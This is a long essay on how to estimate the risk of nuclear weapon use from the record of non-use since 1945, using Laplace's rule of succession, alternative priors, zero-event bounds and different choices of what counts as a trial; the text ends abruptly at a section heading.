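# What eighty years of nuclear non-use implies about the risk of use

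## The record since 1945 and the question it raises

Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in August 1945, when the United States dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima on the 6th and another on Nagasaki on the 9th. According to UN News' *Hiroshima fosters hope, 81 years on from nuclear catastrophe* (2026), the two explosions killed around 120,000 people, a similar number died later of burns and radiation injuries, and about 650,000 survived. The bombings came three days apart, against the same enemy at the end of the same war, so for most purposes they count as a single campaign. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon against an enemy in the more than eighty-one years since. This record is called non-use, and people draw very different conclusions from it about the remaining risk.

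The run of non-use was still unbroken in early December 2026, although a possible US nuclear strike on Iran had been publicly discussed that autumn. The United States had been fighting Iran since February, and one Iranian site, Pickaxe Mountain, may lie as deep as 100 metres under granite, where even the largest conventional American bombs would struggle to destroy it. President Trump said in mid-October that he would not use a nuclear weapon in that war, according to Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). Two weeks later the commentator Tucker Carlson wrote, without offering evidence, that a nuclear strike on Iran might be days away. The White House answered that Carlson had no insight into military planning, and Cook (2026), in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, judged any such strike very unlikely. On 30 November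 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only guarantee that they will "never be used again", according to UN News' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026).

A shortage of weapons does not explain the record. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their annual count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that the world held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for armed forces to use, in some cases after preparation. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

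Tests have also shown that the weapons work. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists more than 2,000 test explosions since the first on 16 July 1945, 528 of them in the atmosphere. Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?* gives a total of at least 2,056, or about a thousand tests for each bomb dropped in war. The exact number depends on what counts as a test. India's three simultaneous explosions on 11 May 1998 count as one test and Pakistan's five on 28 May as another, as Our World in Data (2026) explains. The tally also leaves out the Vela incident, a suspected test in 1979, because no government has officially declared it a test.

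| State | First test | Tests counted | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,030 | 5,042 |
| Russia (formerly Soviet Union) | 1949 | 715 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 45 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 210 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 45 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 3 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 2 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 6 | 60 |
| Israel | none confirmed | – | 90 |
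| Total | | 2,056 | 12,187 |

The warhead figures, which include retired warheads, and the years of first tests come from Kristensen and Korda, the test counts from Live Science.

Testing has nearly stopped too. North Korea carried out the last undisputed test in 2017 (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). But in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so. Russia and China deny it (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

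Nuclear weapons might have been used in several wars and crises since 1945. In Arms Control Wonk's *Seventy Years Without an A-Bombing* (2015), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, reviewed the obvious ones: the Korean and Vietnam wars, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Kargil war, which India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides by Bunn (2026), adds Russia's war on Ukraine and the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, which was the first large-scale exchange of air, missile and drone attacks between nuclear-armed states. In Ukraine, Russia has fired the conventionally armed Oreshnik, a missile that can also carry nuclear warheads.

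### What counts as use, and four events to keep apart

Use means a nuclear detonation against an enemy in war, which excludes tests, accidents and threats. Excluding threats is less obvious, because in ordinary speech a government that brandishes nuclear weapons is "using" them. *Hiroshima's Question* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that Hiroshima's Peace Declaration of August 2026 opened with a complaint about invasions that employ nuclear weapons as "tools of intimidation". But if threats counted as use, there would be no record of non-use to explain. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 75 states have joined, also distinguishes use from threats, forbidding both but listing them separately.

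Krepon's essay includes a harder case, in which a state that is losing ground might set off one weapon over its own territory or at sea to signal its adversary to stop advancing. One could argue either way about whether that counts as a detonation against an enemy. No state has done it, so the answer doesn't affect the record, but anyone betting on future use would want to settle the question beforehand.

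Even once "use" is defined, people who discuss "the risk of nuclear war" may mean any of four events, and the years since 1945 are better evidence about some of them than about others.

The broadest category is any wartime nuclear detonation, by anyone against any target. The evidence here is direct, because such detonations happened in one war and have not happened in any year since. A nuclear strike on Pickaxe Mountain would have been an example.

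It would not have been use between nuclear-armed states, since Iran has no nuclear weapons. Such use has never happened, even in 1945, when only the United States had the bomb. It was also impossible before the first Soviet test in 1949, so the record of non-use between nuclear-armed states is about four years shorter than the full record. More importantly, it excludes many of the occasions that make the full record impressive. North Vietnam could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so American restraint there is weak evidence about how two states would behave if each could destroy the other's cities. Bunn lists an attack on a non-nuclear state without a nuclear ally as a separate way in which leaders might deliberately use the weapons.

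*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a survey of 110 specialists and 41 forecasters with strong track records, defines a nuclear catastrophe as a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people. That is at least about forty times the number killed in Hiroshima and Nagasaki together, which the UN puts at about 240,000. A catastrophe cannot occur without a first detonation, so the eighty-one years without nuclear use have also been free of catastrophe. But the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that someone uses a weapon multiplied by the chance that the war then grows to that size. Suppose, purely for illustration, that use has a chance of 1% a year and that one use in ten would escalate to 10 million deaths. The chance of catastrophe is then about 0.1% a year. The decades without use help to estimate the first probability but provide almost no evidence about the second,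 because in the only war in which nuclear weapons were used, only one side had them. Evidence about the chance of escalation has to come from elsewhere. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, argue that forecasting, which means estimating the probability of specified events, can help people to understand and manage escalation.

The last outcome is human extinction through nuclear war. Its absence from the record is unusual evidence, because no one could have observed anything else. Forecasters treat it separately from the other outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 people gave separate answers about nuclear use that kills more than 1,000 people, nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction.

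Nuclear extinction would require a nuclear catastrophe, and a catastrophe would require the use of nuclear weapons. Each outcome is therefore no more likely than the one it requires, so an upper bound on the chance of any use is also an upper bound on the chance of the larger disasters. But the chance of extinction could be tiny even if the chance that someone sets off a single weapon is high.

### Annual and cumulative risk

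The annual probability of use is the chance of at least one wartime use in a given year. Even when this probability is small, the risk accumulates over many years. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gives the example of a traveller who takes 100 flights in a year, each with a 1-in-100 chance of a serious delay. The traveller is more likely than not to be seriously delayed at least once.

The same sum works for years. If the chance of use is 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 99%. The chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, about 98%, and the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, about 37%. What remains is the chance of at least one use in the century:

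1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63

This 63% is the cumulative risk. It is below 100% because uses averaging one per century would not be evenly spaced, so some centuries would have two or three and others none. Bunn makes the point with a smaller annual risk, one in a thousand, which by the same formula comes to just under 10% over a century.

All of this assumes that the 1% stays at 1%, an assumption called stationarity, and there are many reasons to doubt it. One state had the bomb in 1945 and nine have it now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Guterres told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the number of warheads is rising for the first time in decades. By Kristensen and Korda's count, the world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling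 warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025.

Risk may also be concentrated in a few bad weeks. Bunn cites President Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was one in three. If one year in a century carried a risk of one in three and the other ninety-nine carried none, the average would be about a third of a percent a year, which is far too low for the one dangerous year and too high for all the others.

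Nobody can look up the annual probability of nuclear use, so people can only form beliefs about it and revise them. The prior is a person's degree of belief before taking the record into account, and the posterior is the degree of belief afterwards. Suppose someone starts at even odds between two views, that the chance of use has been 1% a year all along and that it has been 0.1%. Eighty-one years in a row without use had a 44% chance of happening if the figure was 1%, and a 92% chance if it was 0.1%. The record is roughly twice as probable on the lower figure, so the odds move to about two to one in its favour, and belief in the 1% figure falls modestly, from 50% to 32%. Someone who began at nine to one in favour of the 1% figure would still favour it, at about four to one. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the prior, and Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for the chance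 of an event after a run of trials, assumes a particular one.

### Two readings of the same record

Many people take the record to show that use is unlikely. Since 1945, governments with working nuclear weapons have fought long wars, lost some of them, and confronted each other in crises, all without using those weapons. Two well-known explanations are deterrence, the threat of unacceptable retaliation, and the nuclear taboo, a shared sense that using these weapons would be wrong or unthinkable. Bunn grants that deterrence makes a rational decision to begin a nuclear war "hard to imagine". Krepon thought in 2015 that the norm against use was growing stronger every year. Guterres, in the same speech to the review conference, said the world escaped the abyss because leaders "stood together and said: enough". If causes like these have prevented use all along, and still do, then eighty-one years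 of non-use are a reason to expect more.

Others conclude that the world has been fortunate. They look more at how the crises unfolded than at how they ended. The evidence for this view includes Kennedy's estimate of one in three and the Berlin crisis of 1961, when, by Bunn's account, the president was briefed on an option for a nuclear first strike. It also includes an estimate by US agencies in 2022 that Vladimir Putin would be as likely as not to use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Because that estimate was conditional, it does not mean that the overall chance of nuclear use was even. If guesses like these were even roughly right, nobody could safely have counted on the good outcomes, and the record is partly luck. Some of the routes to war on Bunn's slides, such as accidents, unauthorised launches and decisions based on false information, do not require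 any leader to want one. Guterres warned in 2022 that humanity was "one misunderstanding, one miscalculation away from nuclear annihilation", as Walton (2026) recalls in *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears*.

As Guterres's two remarks suggest, the same person can hold much of both views. Krepon credits the outcome in Cuba to "the grace of God and wise decision-making." A crisis can pass both because leaders were careful and because nothing beyond their control went wrong, and the two sides disagree about how much each contributed. The length of the record can't settle this alone, since both views are consistent with zero uses. Krepon also recalls that few people, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, expected a norm of non-use to exist, let alone last seventy years. Those who think use is unlikely can argue that the pessimists misjudged the world, but those who think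 the world has been fortunate can answer that the pessimists judged it quite well and the less likely outcome happened.

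## What zero events in eighty-one years can show

The simplest way to estimate the risk from the record is to treat each year since August 1945 as one trial and assume that every trial had the same unknown chance of use, p. Neither assumption is safe, because years may be the wrong unit to count and the chance may have changed over time, which is the stationarity problem again. But if we accept both, we can calculate exactly how much we can learn about p from a run of zeros, and it is less than most people expect.

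### From quiet years to a probability

The method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who explained it in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) with an urn. The urn holds two balls, each black or white. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws come up white. That result was certain if both balls are white and had a 1/4 chance if only one is. Anyone who began with even odds between these two possibilities should now assign a probability of 4/5 to two white balls and 1/5 to one of each. The chance that a third draw is white is then 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

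For nuclear use, p could have any value from 0 to 1. Laplace's proposal for an unknown chance is to treat all these values as equally likely beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The calculation then has four steps:

1. If the annual chance of use is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row (years without use) is (1 − p)^n.
2. Averaged over all values of p, that chance is ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).
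3. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the posterior, (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which piles up near zero as n grows.
4. The chance of use next year is the average of p under this posterior: ∫p(n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2).

The rule of succession estimates the chance that an event will occur in the next year as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of years observed and s is the number in which the event occurred. With no nuclear attacks in 81 years, the estimate is 1/83, or about 1.2%. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear attack and one without.

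Laplace applied the rule to five thousand years of unbroken sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He immediately added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident. The same caveat applies to the 1.2%, which is based only on the count of years. But people still disagree about what has kept nuclear weapons from being used, whereas astronomers agree about why the sun rises.

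A uniform prior is also only one way to express ignorance. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys favoured a prior that puts extra weight on values close to 0 and close to 1. Both priors are beta priors, which have two settings, a and b, and work as though someone had already seen a events in a + b trials. After n quiet years, the estimate for the next one is a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 0.5, which gives 0.5/82, about 0.6%, half of Laplace's figure.

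If the world had seen ten nuclear wars in 81 years, the choice of prior would hardly matter, because the two priors would give estimates of 13.3% and 12.8%. With no events, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that shrinking the prior's parameter *a* can bring the estimate as close to zero as one likes. They conclude that these supposedly neutral priors are "not really noninformative" when no events have occurred.

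### The highest rate that fits the record

One can avoid choosing a prior by asking a narrower question: how high could p be before 81 quiet years became a surprise? By convention a surprise is a result with a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^81 = 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6% a year.

This is the 95% zero-event bound. It is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. Doctors know this approximation as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it as valid for more than 30 cases. For eighty-one years, it gives 3/81, or 3.7%.

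The bound is a worst case, and people who treat it as an estimate will overstate the risk. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a single best estimate, which comes to 0.5% a year for nuclear use. The same confusion arises with medicines, where regulators want companies to use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make rare side effects look more common than they are. There is no matching lower bound, because the value of p that best fits an unbroken record is zero.

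The bound looks more alarming as a waiting time. If uses come at random with an average gap of μ years, the chance of a gap longer than 81 years is e^(−81/μ), which falls to 5% when μ is 27 years. At that average, the next use would have an even chance of coming within 19 years. A two-sided 95% interval for μ, which leaves 2.5% at each end, runs from 22 years to about 3,200. The eight decades of non-use that a politician might cite as proof that deterrence works would therefore also fit, though only just, an average of one nuclear attack per generation.

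| Constant annual chance of use | Average gap between uses | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.02% |
| 5% | 20 years | 1.6% |
| 2% | 50 years | 19% |
| 1% | 100 years | 44% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 92% |

The record is useful for ruling out the high rates at the top of the table. Eighty-one years without nuclear use are more than two thousand times as probable at 1% a year as at 10%, which outweighs any reasonable prior in favour of 10%. Between 1% and 0.1%, the factor is only about two. For it to reach twenty, non-use would have to last 331 years, until 2276. Yet this is the difference people care about, because a rate of 1% implies a nuclear attack about once a century and 0.1% implies one about once a millennium.

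Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who turned to nuclear risk in the 1980s, has estimated the annual probability of a full-scale nuclear war by setting upper and lower bounds. In *An existential discussion* (2021), written with Cerf, he argues that it must be below 10%, because the world has got through some sixty years of deterrence, and above 0.1%. From these bounds he estimates 1% a year, give or take a factor of about three. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), by a committee of the US National Academies, lists this kind of bracketing among the methods for studying the risk.

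But only the upper limit comes from the years without nuclear use. The lower one rests on a judgment about how dangerous crises are. Hellman imagines a thousand more years of current policy, expects about ten crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones, and judges that civilisation would probably not survive them all. The 1% is the midpoint between the two limits on a scale of powers of ten, so someone who put the lower limit at 0.01% would get 0.3%. In a separate chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman concedes that a coin landing tails sixty-six times in a row, once for each year since 1955, is a poor guide to the chance of heads, and turns to the near misses for more evidence.

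### Why 1.2% a year should not be compounded like a coin toss

A coin with a known bias has the same chance of heads on every toss. The 1.2% is different, because it averages over many possible rates and each further quiet year would lower it. The rule gives 1/83 for next year, 1/84 for the year after if next year is quiet, and so on. The chance of getting through the next m years is therefore a product in which nearly everything cancels:

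82/83 × 83/84 × … × (81 + m)/(82 + m) = 82/(82 + m)

After n years without nuclear use, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 81 quiet years so far, the chance of 19 more, which would complete a century, is 82/101, or 81%. The chance of 100 more is 82/182, or 45%. Treating the 1/83 chance of use next year as a fixed annual risk gives 79% and 30% instead. This error is trivial over two decades, but over a century it raises the estimated chance of nuclear use from 55% to 70%. The formula also gives even odds of another 82 quiet years, close to the result of Copernican arguments, which use only the age of the record.

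A cruder example shows why the two methods give different answers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that nuclear use is practically impossible and a 50% chance that the risk is 2% a year. Their estimate for next year is then 1%. Treating each year as an independent 1% risk gives a 63% chance of use over a century. But the 50% chance that use is practically impossible keeps their estimate below 50% over any period, and over a century it is 43%.

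The gap is widest for people who start with a high estimate of the risk. If the risk is fixed at 5% a year, the chance of a century without nuclear use is 0.6%. Someone who also starts at 5% but holds that estimate loosely, as if they had seen one use in twenty years, would lower it to 1.7% after forty years without use. From the start, they should give a century without use a chance of 19/119, or about one in six.

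Hellman also compounds an annual risk, concluding that at 1% a year, a child born today with a life expectancy of 85 years has a less than even chance of living that long without a nuclear war. This conclusion happens to hold even after allowing for uncertainty about the rate. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.3%, 1% or 3%, roughly Hellman's own range, the chance of war within 85 years is still about 57%. Uncertainty lowers the cumulative risk for a given average rate, but the average here is 1.4% rather than 1%, and the two effects cancel.

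The model assumes a constant p, so as the years pass, the estimate of p falls but the danger itself does not. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) describes a real decline in risk, using an example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and governments cut it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the total for all time is about 5%, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to 5. The article also argues that coin tosses are a poor model because one year's events change the odds for the next, so that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 precisely because 1962 had been so frightening.

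### Whether the uniform prior is too pessimistic

A uniform prior puts half its weight on annual chances of nuclear attack above 50%. Someone who held it in August 1945 would have given even odds to an attack within a year, and a 1/82 chance to the next 81 years passing without one. Many people in 1945 were pessimistic, but it is hard to justify that much pessimism. The Jeffreys prior does somewhat better, giving 81 years without an attack a chance of about 6%.

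Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk of a nuclear strike on London, using a lower probability than Laplace's rule gives, for similar reasons. Nuño Sempere, a member of the group, counted from 1953 for Russian weapons, which gives a 1/71 (1.4%) chance per year of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. He then halved that figure, with a note in his model that "Laplace tends to overestimate stuff". The halving is a rule of thumb, but the result is almost exactly what the Jeffreys prior would have given.

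The group as a whole had a more substantial argument, that even 0.38% a year, an earlier estimate for a US–Russian exchange, was too high for the period after the Cold War because governments had new ways to de-escalate and had learned from close calls. With the war in Ukraine under way, its own forecast for NATO and Russia was higher, about 0.8% a year. But this argument is an objection to treating p as constant, and if p can change, it could also rise, for example because New START has expired.

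A more technical complaint is that the uniform prior makes eventual use certain, because under Laplace's formula the chance of a further run of quiet years shrinks towards zero as the run lengthens. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace this unease to the nineteenth century, when the mathematician Augustus De Morgan called such results "merely minima", meaning that other knowledge could justify more confidence that a pattern will continue. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different prior, with half on the hypothesis that the exception never happens and the other half spread uniformly. After n quiet years, the chance of an exception in the next year is then 1/(n + 2)². For nuclear use that is 1 in 6,889, or about 0.015%, some eighty times lower than Laplace's figure.

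It would be rash to take comfort from this. A prior of only 1% on "never" rises to 45% after 81 quiet years because the alternative made that record so unlikely. A steady risk of 0.1% a year would give a 92% chance of the same record, compared with 100% under "never", so 81 quiet years are almost no evidence for "never" over such a low risk. Haldane's rule suits claims that may well hold without exception, such as Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers, but it is strange to believe that weapons on high alert have an annual chance of use of exactly zero.

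Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that reflects what people already know. Their example is a new contrast agent for medical scans, which doctors had given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%. But the older agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and with a prior based on that figure, the next patient's risk is 0.022%.

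Nuclear weapons have no older agent to supply the starting figure, and agreeing on one would not be enough to settle the current risk estimate. Suppose everyone had started in 1945 with an expected risk of 1% a year. After eighty-one years without nuclear use, people who had held that estimate firmly, as if they had seen one use in a hundred years, would now estimate the annual risk at 1/181, or 0.55%. People who had held it loosely, as if they had seen a tenth of a use in ten years, would now estimate it at 0.1/91, or 0.11%. The two estimates differ by a factor of five only because the groups began with different levels of confidence in the same figure.

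### Whether nuclear war has a meaningful probability

Because the estimate depends so much on the prior, some people conclude that the question has no numerical answer. Others say that if nobody can know, the chance must be 50/50. In *Wiblin, Probability, and Nuclear War*, Rob Wiblin answers the second group by asking for the chance of a total nuclear war in the next 100 years, in the 100 years from 2121, and in the next 200 years. He argues that anyone who replies "50/50" to all three has contradicted themselves. Strictly, the answers are consistent if war in either century guarantees war in the other, but nobody believes that. If the two centuries were independent, the third answer would have to be 75%.

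That rules out 50/50 as a default, but it doesn't answer people who decline to give any number, and they have better arguments. The National Academies committee found little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and added that engineers' methods for reactors and bridges work less well against intelligent adversaries who adapt. Vinton Cerf, the internet pioneer who wrote the other half of the exchange with Hellman, thinks numbers are unnecessary and easy to twist. He considers any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange unacceptable.

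Scoblic and Mandel (2022) defend putting numbers on the risk. They cite forecasting tournaments, in which some people proved good at assigning probabilities to political events that looked unpredictable. To estimate the risk of a nuclear strike on NATO cities during the war in Ukraine, they multiplied a 5% chance that NATO troops would fight Russian forces, a 95% chance that Russia would respond with tactical nuclear weapons, and a 50% chance that the war would then spread to cities, which gave about 2.4%. The 5% is the midpoint of what NATO means by "highly unlikely", and using 1% instead would have cut the total to about 0.5%. The calculation is still useful because it shows readers which guess to dispute. But tournaments offer less reassurance about probabilities this small, because it takes many resolved questions to tell a forecaster who is right to say 1% from one who should have said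 0.1%, and nuclear war supplies at most one a year.

The record can support a conclusion without supporting a precise probability. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old criticism of Laplace's approach, which Karl Popper pressed: evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well can't change their ranking. "Leaders will always hold back" and "leaders will hold back while anyone remembers 1945" both predict every quiet year so far, so whichever looked likelier beforehand still does. Martin and colleagues propose a looser scale of belief, on which a hypothesis can be fully compatible with the evidence and still get no positive support from it. On that scale, one could say that the record counts against rates above a few per cent a year and leaves all lower rates open.

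Many decisions need no more than that. The National Academies committee suggests that relative risks, such as how much one policy would reduce the danger compared with another, may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones. But the hardest decision, whether to keep relying on deterrence, needs at least a rough absolute figure. Hellman asks whether anyone can responsibly stake civilisation on deterrence if the chance that it fails is "totally unknown". A government that relies on deterrence still takes that risk if it refuses to estimate it.

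## What should count as a trial

Treating each year as one trial was a convenience, since governments don't decide once a year whether to use nuclear weapons. One could also count days, crises, wars or presidents, or start the count later than 1945. Some of these choices barely change the estimate of 1.2% a year, while others double it.

### Days, years and decades

Eighty-one years contain about 29,585 days. If each day is a trial, with a uniform prior on the daily chance of use, Laplace's rule puts the chance of use in the next 365 days at 365/(29,585 + 365 + 1), or 1.2%. Yearly trials give the same figure, so the choice of unit appears to make little difference.

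But the two calculations start from very different beliefs. A uniform prior on the yearly chance implies a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year. A uniform prior on the daily chance implies a 50% chance of use on the first day and a 99.7% chance (365/366) by the end of the first year. The results agree because the rule adds only two imaginary trials, and both two days and two years are short compared with the real record of 81 years. Both calculations also count one of these imaginary trials as a use, which largely determines the answer, so their agreement is not evidence that 1.2% is right.

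When the record is short, the length of time counted as one trial also affects the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial estimates a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet. One who treats it as ten yearly trials estimates 11/21, or 52%. Before seeing any data, the first would have given a quiet decade a 1/2 chance and the second only 1/11.

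Sevilla and Erdil address this by treating events as arriving at an unknown rate in continuous time. After T years without an event, the chance of t more without one is 1/(1 + t/T), whatever unit of time is used. For nuclear weapons, this gives a 1/82 chance of use next year, again 1.2%. The formula still includes one imaginary event, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

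### When the count begins

The start date matters more. Counting from 1945 gives one year with a use and 81 without, for an estimate of (1 + 1)/(82 + 2), or 2.4%. Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear-armed state, gives 77 years without use and an estimate of 1/79, or 1.3%. Counting from the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, gives 35 years without use and an estimate of 1/37, or 2.7%.

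The last figure is high because starting the count in 1991 discards 46 quiet years of evidence, which moves the estimate back towards the uniform prior's starting point of 50%. The 95% zero-event bound also rises, from 3.6% to 8.2%. Neither increase means that the danger has grown, and many people who would start there think the world became safer in 1991.

Someone estimating the risk in 1991 would already have had the Cold War's 46 quiet years as evidence. Laplace's rule would then have given a 1/48 chance of use in the next year, rather than 50%. Updating that estimate with the 35 quiet years since gives 1/83, the same as the full record. Choosing a start date therefore means choosing how much the Cold War should count. If each of its quiet years counts for half, the estimate is 1/60, or 1.7%.

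Deciding whether to count 1945 is harder, and people disagree even about the raw frequency. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, count one nuclear war in 72 years, while Scoblic and Mandel put the base rate at zero because, in their view, nobody has ever fought a nuclear war. Baum and colleagues don't trust their own figure because the United States invented the bomb during a war it was already fighting, which cannot happen again, and no other state then had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

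There is also a statistical reason to leave 1945 out. Sevilla and Erdil explain that if someone chooses a period because it opens with an event, that event was certain to be included, so it is not evidence about the rate. This applies if one starts the count at Hiroshima because it was the first use. But one could instead start on 16 July 1945, when the first test showed that the weapon worked, and the use three weeks later would then be evidence. When estimating the chance of any wartime use, it seems wrong to ignore the one occasion on which a government had the weapon, was at war and used it, though 1945 has no bearing on the chance of use between nuclear-armed states.

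### States, crises and wars

Years are also a crude measure of exposure, or how much opportunity there is for the event to happen. The table applies Laplace's rule to several alternatives. The numbers of crises and wars are illustrative because no agreed list exists.

| Trial | Trials without use | Chance per trial | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 29,585 | 0.003% | 1.2% |
| One year | 81 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
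| One state's possession for a year | about 500 | 0.2% | 1.8% with nine states |
| Serious crisis | 10 | 8.3% | 1.0% on average |
| War that a nuclear-armed state was losing or could not win | 5 | 14% | 0.9% on average |
| One US president's time in office | 14 | 6.3% | 1.1% on average |

If each year that a state has nuclear weapons counts as a trial, the years since each state's first test add up to 460. Including Israel, which has never confirmed a test but has probably had weapons since the late 1960s, brings the total to a little over 500. Counting this way gives a higher estimate of the risk next year than counting calendar years, because nine states have nuclear weapons now, compared with an average of about six over the whole period. It also assumes that Britain's weapons are as likely to be used in a given year as Pakistan's, which few people would accept.

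For use between nuclear-armed states, the natural unit is a pair of states. Nine states make 36 pairs, which have existed for about 1,600 years in total, and this gives a 2.2% chance that at least one pair will see nuclear use next year. But most of these pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel that could lead to war. Counting only hostile pairs would be better, but people don't agree on which pairs are hostile.

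Crises are the most interesting unit. Ten crises without nuclear use give a 1/12 chance of use in the next one. Ten in 81 years is about one every eight years, so the average risk is 10/81 × 1/12, or 1.0% a year. But few years have a risk close to that average. If use can only come out of a crisis, the risk is zero in a year without one and 3/14, or 21%, in a year with three.

The count of ten crises is a guess, and the estimated chance of use per crisis depends heavily on it. The rule gives 1/5 with three crises and 1/62 with sixty. The average annual chance changes much less, from 0.7% to 1.2%, because a higher count means more occasions for use but a lower estimate for each. Disagreement about what counts as a crisis therefore matters much more when a government is judging the risk of a current crisis than when someone is estimating the long-run average.

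Adding harmless incidents to a list of crises makes every crisis look safer. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the one that did. In one, in 1973, Israel's prime minister reportedly authorised the assembly of thirteen nuclear weapons while Syria and Egypt were attacking. In another, in 1971, the Soviet Union sent a flotilla to the Bay of Bengal, and reports that its submarine carried nuclear weapons seem to have come from a misunderstanding of the term "nuclear submarine". A simple count gives these two incidents the same weight. Baum and colleagues don't calculate a probability from their list, partly because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war.

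The five wars in the table are Korea, Vietnam, the Soviet and American wars in Afghanistan, and Russia's war in Ukraine. They are good evidence that a state can fail to win a war and still not use its nuclear weapons. But in all five, the enemy on the battlefield had no nuclear weapons and did not threaten to conquer the nuclear-armed state. They are little evidence about wars in which the enemy has nuclear weapons or threatens conquest.

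### Many trials in one crisis

Laplace's rule also requires the trials to be independent (Zabell 1989), and nuclear incidents are not. Several of the 60 incidents on the list come from the crisis of October 1962, including a satellite that looked like a missile heading for Florida and an intruder alarm that sounded as a launch alarm. The same few leaders, with the same fears and advisers, were in charge during all of them. If those leaders were unusually careful, every incident was likely to end well, and the fifth good outcome added little evidence to the first four.

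Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. If n trials come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 60 incidents fall into groups of five, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much evidence as 20 independent incidents. The 95% upper bound on the chance of use per incident then rises from about 5% to 14%. At a correlation of 1, the 60 incidents provide as much evidence as 12, one for each group. The correlation can't be estimated from the outcomes, because they are all the same, so it has to come from judgment about how the incidents unfolded.

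Years without nuclear use also depend on each other. Eight such years under one president are good evidence about a ninth under the same president, but much weaker evidence about a successor. To estimate the risk under a new president, it is better to count presidents than years. Fourteen people have held the office since the war, and none has used a nuclear weapon since 9 August 1945. That record is compatible with a chance of up to 19% that the next president will use one at some point. The annual average is still about 1%, but the figure for a new leader is much less certain than 81 years without use would suggest.

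### When the risk itself changes

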